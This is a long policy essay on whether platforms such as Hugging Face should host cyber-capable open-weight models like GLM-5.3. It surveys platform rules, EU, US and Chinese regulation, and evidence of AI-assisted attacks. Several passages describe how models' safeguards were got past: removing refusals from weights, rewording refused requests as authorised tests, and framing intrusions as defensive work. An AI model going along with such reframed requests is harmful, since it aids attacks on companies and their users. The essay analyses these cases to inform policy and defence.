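An unmodified model such as GLM-5.3 has many ordinary uses, so it is hard to argue that its developer designed it for unauthorised access. Z.ai trained the model on cyber tasks but presents it as an aid to defenders. The policy would allow an even more capable model on the same grounds, because it sets no capability limit for general-purpose models.

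The copy without refusals is more convenient for attackers, and also for security testers whose requests the original would have blocked. With no stated use, Hugging Face can only guess which group the uploader had in mind. Hugging Face hosts thousands of modified models, which suggests that it normally allows them.

The policy prohibits the copy if the uploader adds a label promoting it for attacks, even though the weights are unchanged. The October removal is consistent with this reading. The rule is easy to avoid because an uploader can delete the label and upload the same file again.

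The label still matters somewhat, because it helps people with bad intentions find the model and encourages them to use it for attacks. Removing models that are openly promoted for hacking makes the platform less useful to criminals looking for them. But a rule based on labels is hardest on uploaders who describe their models honestly. Security professionals routinely call authorised tests "offensive", so even an alarming label may come from someone doing legitimate work.

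A red-team model helps people imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences. If the uploader limits it to authorised tests, it isn't designed for unauthorised access, but it may still write malicious code, because a realistic test sometimes needs it. Neither prohibition makes an exception for gated repositories. If Hugging Face added one, it would need to check how the gate works, since an automatic gate admits anyone with an account.

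The policy appears to prohibit datasets of working exploits, even if a researcher collected them to test defences. A working exploit is content designed to gain unauthorised access, and the two prohibitions contain no exception for security research. A dataset of old exploits for flaws that almost everyone has fixed would probably be much less dangerous than GLM-5.3, which the policy allows. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes the same access controls for datasets as for models, so a researcher could restrict who downloads an exploit dataset.

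Hugging Face could reduce these anomalies by considering both a model's ability and its purpose. For a model derived from a highly capable one, it could require manual approval and a named person responsible for the upload, whatever the label. A weak model with an alarming name might need only a clearer description. This would burden honest users of the most capable models, and the platform would have to decide what level of capability calls for stricter rules. At present it avoids that decision and relies largely on the uploader's choice of words.

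### How GitHub treats exploits

GitHub has a more permissive rule, which grew out of a dispute in March 2021. A security researcher had published a demonstration exploit for serious flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs company email. Criminals were attacking unpatched servers, and GitHub removed the exploit. Other researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub invited comments on new rules in April and adopted a revised version in June.

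GitHub now explicitly allows research into security flaws, malware and exploits, and assumes that the people who publish it have good intentions. It prohibits using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malware to victims. GitHub therefore judges content by how people are using it, rather than mainly by its purpose, as Hugging Face does.

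In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict dual-use content to disrupt an ongoing attack, usually by requiring people to log in to see it. GitHub removes content only as a last resort, keeps restrictions temporary where possible, and lets owners appeal. It recommends that researchers clearly describe any potentially harmful content and give a contact address for complaints.

Under these rules, GitHub would normally welcome the dataset of exploits and the red-team model. It would probably also allow the copy labelled for attacks, unless somebody was using that copy's page in a live attack. GitHub encourages uploaders to describe their projects candidly, although the same description could lead Hugging Face to remove the upload.

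GitHub's approach works better for exploits than for models. When malware fetches a file from GitHub during an attack, GitHub can see the requests and cut them off. A downloaded model can run without contacting the host again, so the host might never see the widespread abuse that would justify a restriction.

Temporary restrictions also make more sense for an exploit than for a model. An exploit becomes less useful as people repair the flaw it attacks, so a delay of a few weeks can protect many people by giving them time to make the repair. A model can still be used to find other flaws after that one is repaired.

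GitHub uses a different test for some other harms from AI. It prohibits projects designed or promoted for making child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or nonconsensual intimate images. It considers a project's context, including how the owner has configured and marketed it. Hugging Face could apply a similar test to hacking models. Uploaders would then gain little by deleting an incriminating label if they left instructions for attacking companies on the page.

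### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face may soon have an owner with a large interest in these decisions. On September 3, 2026, the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, a post by Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026).

The purchase is not complete, though some coverage describes it that way. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027. Nvidia's results of November 17 still referred to an agreement to acquire the company, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

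The announcement did not immediately change the content policy. When ConductAtlas last captured the policy, on October 21, it had recorded no changes, and the policy was still dated April 2025. Hugging Face therefore removed the modified GLM-5.3 in early October under wording that was about 18 months old.

Jensen Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models "from every model builder" and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. Taken literally, this includes people who remove safeguards, though Huang was probably thinking of Nvidia's competitors. He also wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation. This might mean testing models for hacking ability before publication, or giving customers better information about performance. Huang did not specify which in the announcement.

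Huang has since resigned as chief executive, as Wheatley (2026) reported on November 17 in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, so his blog post is a weak guarantee of how Nvidia will run the platform in 2027.

Stricter limits on downloads could hurt Nvidia's business, because it sells the chips that many people use to run downloaded models and is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. But Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support limits, because it has more to lose than Hugging Face does now if an attacker uses a model from the platform to cause a disaster.

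The GitHub dispute shows how ownership can affect trust in a platform's decisions. In 2021, researchers had reason to ask whether GitHub would have removed the exploit if it had attacked another company's product. Once the deal closes, Hugging Face will face the same question whenever it removes exploits for Nvidia's software. When it keeps a dangerous model that increases demand for Nvidia's chips, it will also face the question of whether those sales influenced the decision. Publishing the reasons for each decision would let outsiders check for favouritism.

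## What governments ask of developers and hosts

Hugging Face and GitHub set their own rules on hacking tools and can change them. Governments can impose duties that a company can't drop, but they have to decide whether to place them on the developer that trains a model, the host that stores or runs it, or the user who attacks someone with it.

In most countries, breaking into a computer system is already a crime, whether or not an AI model found the flaw. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, creates no new offence. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud when attackers use AI (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Criminal law mostly takes effect after an attack, and only if the police can identify and arrest the attacker. Governments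 that want to prevent attacks therefore look to developers and hosts.

### Developers under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

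The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply.

The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, such as writing technical documentation for regulators. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reduce the danger. A developer outside the EU has the same duties if it offers its model there, and making the model downloadable from a public site can count as an offer.

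The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its hacking ability. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, for example, took similar amounts of computing but differ greatly in that ability. The Commission's power to add models is therefore important for cyber.

The rules also don't cover most people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who alters another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who uploads a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed would not normally have to assess its risks.

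A voluntary Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. It names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must examine, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes making attacks easier for people with little skill and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. The Code suggests safeguards such as delaying the release of a model's weights, which Z.ai did for eleven days.

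OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the EU AI Act. Signatories set their own limits on acceptable risk, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework, but the European Commission can question their reasoning.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order to withdraw a closed model could take effect within hours, but an order to withdraw an open-weight model would mainly stop new downloads from the developer's own page.

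### Hosts under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to developers, not to platforms that only store other people's models. Those platforms' main European obligations come from the Digital Services Act, which has applied to hosts of all sizes since February 17, 2024 and covers foreign platforms that serve users in the EU.

Under this law, a host is not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access, or it can lose that protection. Hosts must also give people an easy way to report illegal content and tell uploaders why something was removed. The law bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store, so a government could not use it to make Hugging Face test all 3 million models it hosts.

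The Digital Services Act relies on other laws to define what is illegal. An EU directive from 2013 requires member states to punish people who distribute programs designed or adapted primarily for computer attacks, if they intend the programs to be used for attacks. GLM-5.3 almost certainly falls outside that definition because it has many ordinary uses, so European law has much the same gap as Hugging Face's own policy. A copy that its uploader promotes for making ransomware comes much closer to the definition, although a court would have to decide whether a file of weights counts as a program.

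### The June order against Mythos and Fable

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but in June 2026 its government forced a leading model off the market within hours.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, even one of its own employees in the United States. US export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

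The government did not publish the letter or its evidence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified the order without seeing the government's evidence.

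The legal basis was also weak in places. Commerce had advised companies that using software over the internet, without receiving a copy, was not an export. As Mayer Brown points out, Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to restrict foreigners everywhere. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

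Commerce relaxed the order on June 26, allowing a list of approved organisations to access Mythos 5. In a letter dated June 30, 18 days after imposing the controls, Commerce withdrew them entirely, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports. The withdrawal did not settle whether Commerce had the power to impose the controls.

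Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The June order was fast, but it set no standard for other developers to meet.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Unlike Anthropic, which had faced an order, OpenAI received a request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

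OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it began a limited preview of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The government cleared a wide release about two weeks later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company was formally free to refuse, but Commerce had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, so refusing would probably have seemed risky to a company in its position.

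### A voluntary review that leaves out open models

Executive Order 14409 was supposed to make such reviews more predictable. It asked agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of cyber capability.

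The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. This limits what officials can do under the order but doesn't remove their powers under other laws. Ten days later, Commerce used export law against Anthropic.

The White House showed the framework to companies on August 4 but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models and includes a clause that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The executive order had made no exception for open models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the next day that officials were considering adding open-weight models later.

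The exclusion is misguided, because a review before release matters most for a model that its developer can't recall. The best argument for the exclusion is that the strongest open-weight models come from China, whose companies have little reason to volunteer, so a review would mostly burden their American competitors. As Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3".

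A voluntary scheme also doesn't cover American companies that choose not to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of such gaps, and adds that the government may define covered models too narrowly or find 30 days too short.

### The plans to restrict Chinese models

Officials had other tools for Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that the administration considered in 2025:

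- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect cut off American access without a licence
- issuing an official warning that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches
- using powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models

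Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four. Kimi K3's launch in July 2026 revived the idea of restrictions. By then, some of the officials who had opposed them had left, and concern about cybersecurity had grown. The administration also accused Moonshot of training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Whether a model was copied is a separate issue from whether it is dangerous.

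The plan to make hosts liable would have had the most direct effect on platforms and cloud companies. No company can guarantee that a model with hundreds of billions of weights is secure, so most would probably have stopped offering Chinese models. Hugging Face might then have been unable to use GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and now co-chair of his science advisory council, led the public opposition to restrictions. He argued that the leading closed laboratories, which he called a duopoly by revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He also thought that rules for American developers would help Chinese ones. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) summarises his view of K3 as what happens while the United States sets up approval requirements that China will never follow.

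In August, Sacks pointed out that Americans were already benefiting from Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. The legal technology company Harvey had trained it on legal data to build its own model, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won’t Stop China* (2026).

Sacks is right that an American rule can't stop a Chinese company from training a model, and the Harvey example shows that a ban would have a real drawback. His argument about motives is weaker. Closed laboratories would profit from a ban, but that doesn't make K3 or GLM-5.3 any less able to attack a network. His argument about China also doesn't rule out limits on American hosts, which would affect who can easily get a model even if they didn't affect who builds one.

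Many technology companies shared his conclusion. An industry letter of July 24, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compared open weights to the open-source software that supports most of the internet. The same day, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some Chinese companies seemed certain to go on the Entity List. But the administration changed course after the outcry and focused on making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder.

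Few people in this debate wanted to ban open weights altogether. An expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations said that nobody in Washington was pushing for that, and that officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which are open-weight. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that any model, from any country, should have to pass tests for cyber and other risks before companies could sell or offer it in the United States. For cyber risks, this makes more sense than a ban by nationality, because an attack on a hospital does the same harm whether the attacker uses an American model or a Chinese one.

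### The White House Accord

The next American measure was a promise by companies. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

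- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including cyber risks, and ensures that they don't break into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December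 requirement to hire one by signing a contract.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. According to its text, turning the steps into law may later make sense (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *The Frontier Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further. It defines an acceptable level of risk as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

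Hugging Face did not sign the accord. The four layers apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and include no duty to check what other people upload. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, attended the meeting but did not sign, and that Amazon did not sign either.

Nvidia's signature would change little for Hugging Face even after the purchase goes through, because Nvidia has promised to control its own frontier models, not to screen other people's copies of GLM-5.3. The promise could affect Nvidia's own open-weight models, since its staff and auditor could examine them before release. But none of the four layers sets a condition for publishing weights, and the monitoring they require would not cover downloaded copies.

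### What CAISI and AISI can stop

Neither CAISI nor AISI can block a release by itself. Both test models and publish some of their findings.

CAISI relies on agreements with developers for early access to closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI made such agreements first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls, so a worrying result can reach officials who do have power over a company. OpenAI waited for CAISI's tests before releasing GPT-5.6 widely.

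AISI has less power. When the British government created the institute in 2023, it said that AISI was not a regulator. AISI can't order a developer to delay a model, though the developer may choose to do so because of what AISI finds.

The two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 shows how little this arrangement can do about a foreign open-weight model. They published their results before Moonshot released the weights, but Moonshot had no legal duty to either institute. By publishing, the institutes could still warn defenders, which may be the most useful thing an evaluator can do when it can't prevent a release.

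### China's rules

China could control the release of GLM-5.3 or K3 more directly than any other country, because Chinese companies developed both models. Its main rules on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Some providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules set no level of hacking ability above which a developer must keep a model's weights private.

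A separate Chinese regulation on software flaws, in force since September 2021, prohibits distributing tools made specifically to exploit flaws and endanger networks. It also prohibits giving details of undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The ban on tools would cover an exploit written with GLM-5.3 more easily than the model itself, for the same reason as the European directive. Companies must also report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days, so the Chinese state may learn of a flaw before users have a patch.

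China may add stricter rules. In July 2026, Uren wrote that the government was apparently considering restricting exports of AI technology, including open-weight models. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3's weights in August.

### Where national rules stop

A national rule works best on a company that has staff, customers and money in the country. The table shows how far some existing and proposed measures reach.

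| Measure | Whom it binds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June | American developers of closed models | Weights that a foreign developer has published |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer models in the EU | In practice, foreign developers with little to lose there |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts that serve users in the EU | Private copies, and sites that ignore European law |
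| The shelved US liability plan | American companies hosting Chinese models | Foreign hosts, and attackers with their own hardware |
| Laws against hacking | Anyone who attacks a computer | Attackers whom the police can't identify or arrest |

If the United States ordered Hugging Face to remove GLM-5.3, the platform would comply, and so would a law-abiding hospital that used the model to examine its own software. An attacker could still download the weights from a Chinese platform such as ModelScope or from a mirror site that keeps copies of the files, and people who already had the model could keep using it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes a ban on downloadable models as nearly impossible to enforce for this reason.

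Rules for companies that run models could do more, because many users have to rent the chips that GLM-5.3 needs. A government could require its cloud companies to check who their customers are and watch for attacks, whichever country a model came from. An attacker would then have to buy hardware, hijack somebody else's or rent from a careless foreign company. But the rule would not cover smaller models that run on cheap machines.

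If the United States and China agreed on common conditions for publishing dangerous weights, those conditions could cover most leading developers. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that Trump had turned down such cooperation, despite progress at a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping. A later agreement could govern only future releases.

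## Does hosting cyber-capable models raise the risk of misuse?

No government can recall GLM-5.3, and neither can Hugging Face. It is less clear how much a platform adds to the danger by offering such a model in the first place. The argument that it adds a good deal needs five premises:

1. Some models on hosting platforms can do serious offensive work.
2. Their safeguards do not hold.
3. Attackers gain something from them that they could not get from other tools or from closed models.
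4. If a host removed or gated such a model, some of those attackers would go without it.
5. The harm exceeds the benefit to defenders.

The first four points are enough to show that hosting raises the risk of misuse. The fifth matters for what a host should do about that risk, because someone could accept the first four and still want the models on the platform.

### Attacks on current software

For a few models, the first premise is now hard to deny. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, although Barry places it six to seven months behind the best closed models across many cyber benchmarks. A sceptic can object that benchmarks use old flaws, some of which the model may have memorised, in undefended targets.

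An experiment on Firefox answers much of this objection. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each new version of the browser came out. The model defeated all six versions Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, each time producing a web page that could take a file from any visitor's computer. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

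Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got a similar result when a human expert worked with the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético*, reports that GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser within a day and combined them into an attack, and that the expert spent less than an hour on the work.

These experiments also show the model's limits. Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in the same way and failed. Their work on Firefox cost more than $100,000 in total, including preparation, so a hacker starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000 for the first success. The hacker would also have to get victims to visit the page. GLM-5.3 can do serious offensive work, but it can't break into every target its user chooses, and most of the 3 million models on Hugging Face can't do such work at all.

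### Safeguards on open and closed models

Few people dispute the second premise. Anthropic's testers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Blanco adds that Anthropic's team also removed the model's refusals, which took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost roughly $4,400 on the first attempt. On one standard test, the model then refused about 3% of harmful requests, down from over 90%, and it lost almost none of its ability. Several developers published similar versions within days of the model's release.

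Companies that run an open-weight model for customers could add their own safeguards. However, the Firefox experiment did not trigger any provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's. Ament and colleagues had described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would.

A defender of open models can reply that closed models' safeguards fail too. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), an article on the legal and security site Lawfare, describes a hacker who used the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS Research obtained a copy of the hacker's working files. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker reworded those requests and continued.

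The models dated from late 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since strengthened their safeguards. Uren doesn't conclude from the case that safeguards are useless, because the requests looked like ordinary security work. But the case does weaken arguments that assume closed models are safe and open ones unsafe. The clearer difference is that a closed model's provider can still act after its safeguards have failed.

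### What marginal risk means

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the danger of an open model should be measured against what people could already do without it. They call this difference marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model available − expected harm without it

The second term is never zero, because criminals attacked companies long before language models existed. In the bakery example, if a free program already finds the missing check for negative numbers, a model that also finds it gives the cheat nothing new. But if the cheat can't program and the model carries out the whole fraud, the model adds a great deal.

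Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk. An analyst names the specific threat, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst next presents evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to the automated discovery of software flaws and found little marginal risk from the open models of the time. That finding predates GLM-5.3 by more than two years, but the method is still useful.

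The answer depends on whether the analyst is judging a developer's decision to publish a model or a platform's decision to host it, because each affects the risk of misuse differently.

| Decision | What attackers have otherwise | What the decision adds |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3 | Closed models, older open-weight models and ordinary hacking tools | A more capable model that they can run unobserved |
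| Hugging Face hosts the official copy | The same weights on other sites | An easier and more trustworthy download |
| Hugging Face hosts a copy without refusals | The official copy | A saving of about $4,400 and the skill to make the change |

Most of the public debate is about the first row, but a host controls only the other two. So someone could think Z.ai's release was a serious mistake and still expect a takedown to do little to reduce the risk of misuse.

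### The espionage campaign run through Claude

Attackers can misuse a model even when its weights aren't public. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers presented the work to Claude as legitimate and defensive. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, mostly with publicly available hacking software. The group broke into a small number of its targets. Claude also made things up, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

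Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days establishing its extent. It closed the accounts as it identified them, informed the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The bans ended that use of Claude and the warnings gave victims a chance to respond, but Anthropic detected the activity too late to prevent the successful break-ins. The bans also could not stop the group from opening new accounts or moving to another model. Anthropic is the only source for most of this information and published few technical details that others could check.

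If the group had run a model from downloaded weights, no provider would have seen the operation, and each target would have had to discover it on its own. The case therefore supports both sides, because it shows that a closed model can be useful to a capable attacker and that a company with the logs can sometimes find all the victims at once.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* that most ideas for AI policy and safety assume that a small number of companies run the models and that somebody can intervene at those companies. In his view, that assumption no longer holds once a developer publishes the weights of a model like Kimi K3.

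### The value of leaving no logs

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, published in June 2026 shortly after GLM-5.2 came out, security researcher Joshua Saxe describes what attackers gain from open weights. An attacker who used a closed model had to keep creating fake accounts and getting around the model's refusals. Even when this worked, the provider kept a record that could later reveal the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks the effort and the risk of exposure had discouraged many attackers. With GLM-5.2, they could run a capable agent on eight chips in a warehouse without leaving a record at any AI company.

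On this view, open models add more to an attacker's privacy than to their skill. A closed model may be more capable, but a spy who has spent a year preparing an operation might prefer a slightly weaker one that nobody monitors. Saxe also expected criminals to start selling access to unrestricted models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, according to Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals could use it to build their own versions of the malicious models and stolen access they had been buying from one another. Those buyers would mainly save money. Baker also said that many of the AI-written exploits researchers had found in real attacks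 weren't very good.

The attackers whose records have come to light seem to worry less about surveillance than Saxe supposes, and this is the main difficulty for his argument. The hacker in the OALABS case ran more than 1,000 sessions on two closed models, and even edited a résumé on the computer he was attacking from. The espionage group also accepted the risk of being watched, and Anthropic caught the group.

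### Attacks since GLM-5.3's release

On October 6, 2026, six weeks after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the research institute Ai2, looked for signs of damage and found little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if somebody had accidentally released Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". According to Blanco, Lambert also pointed out that most known attacks involving AI have been publicly attributed to closed models, not open ones.

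Two weeks later, there was a burst of serious security news that people in the industry called "Black October". It included PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an automated French digest, reports that some observers thought attackers were winning, while others saw mostly defensive work, in which researchers disclosed together flaws they had found earlier. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI reportedly counted only about 4 of 16 major incidents as having happened that week.

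Criminals and spies were certainly using AI agents that autumn. The cases below include the clearest published descriptions of the models involved.

| Case | What the attackers used | Bearing on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Claude | None: the provider ran the model |
| Hacker with at least 14 victims, reported June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | None: the providers ran the models |
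| Ransomware affiliates, reported October 2026 | Commercial models reached through OpenRouter | None shown: a service ran the models |
| PHP2Shell attack on firewalls, October 25, 2026 | Claude Code, and a tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models | Unclear |

The ransomware case comes from SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026). Affiliates are freelancers who break into companies and share the ransom with the gang that supplies the malware. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that the affiliates in this case targeted an estimated 62 organisations and a person approved each step the AI agents took. One server held a record of 8,257 messages.

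When a model refused a request, the operator usually rewrote the request as an authorised test instead of switching to another model. Switching would have been easy, because OpenRouter gives customers access to many models through one account. An attacker who doesn't look for a more permissive model gains little from the availability of one. This is some of the best evidence against the third premise, though it comes from a single group.

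Of the incidents in the table, the October 25 attack comes closest to misuse of an open-weight model. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the findings of the Israeli security company Dream, which suspects a group linked to China. The attackers identified about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them down to 240 and took full control of 25, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. They had installed Claude Code on their own system, alongside an attack tool configured for models from DeepSeek and Kimi. Both developers publish weights but also sell online access to their models, so the configuration alone doesn't show who was running them. It also doesn't show how much of the work each model did.

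In other attacks, signs of an AI agent don't show whether open weights were involved, because an agent can run on almost any good model. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack in which a person did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports signs of an agent in a breach of a European government body.

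The most successful ransomware crews may not be using AI attack agents much. In the blog *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, BushidoToken (2026), an analyst who follows ransomware daily, found newer and smaller groups experimenting with automated attack software, but no sign that affiliates of leading operations such as Akira and Qilin were doing so. If that is right, AI helps less skilled attackers most, and they are also the ones a hosting platform has the best chance of stopping.

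On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert still largely stood by his earlier judgement, but said he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He expects that companies will have to make expensive changes to how they maintain software, and thinks people will manage, though not smoothly.

Lambert's position is closer to the one he criticises than it sounds. In the October 6 post, he accepted that an open Mythos would have caused "a clear increase in cybersecurity incidents", which is a rise in risk, though he expected existing trends to accelerate without a sudden change in kind. He disagrees mainly with people who predicted a catastrophe, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

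### Why missing attribution is weak evidence

Nobody has publicly tied a severe attack to a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. This is limited evidence of safety, because such a link would be hard to establish even if such attacks were common.

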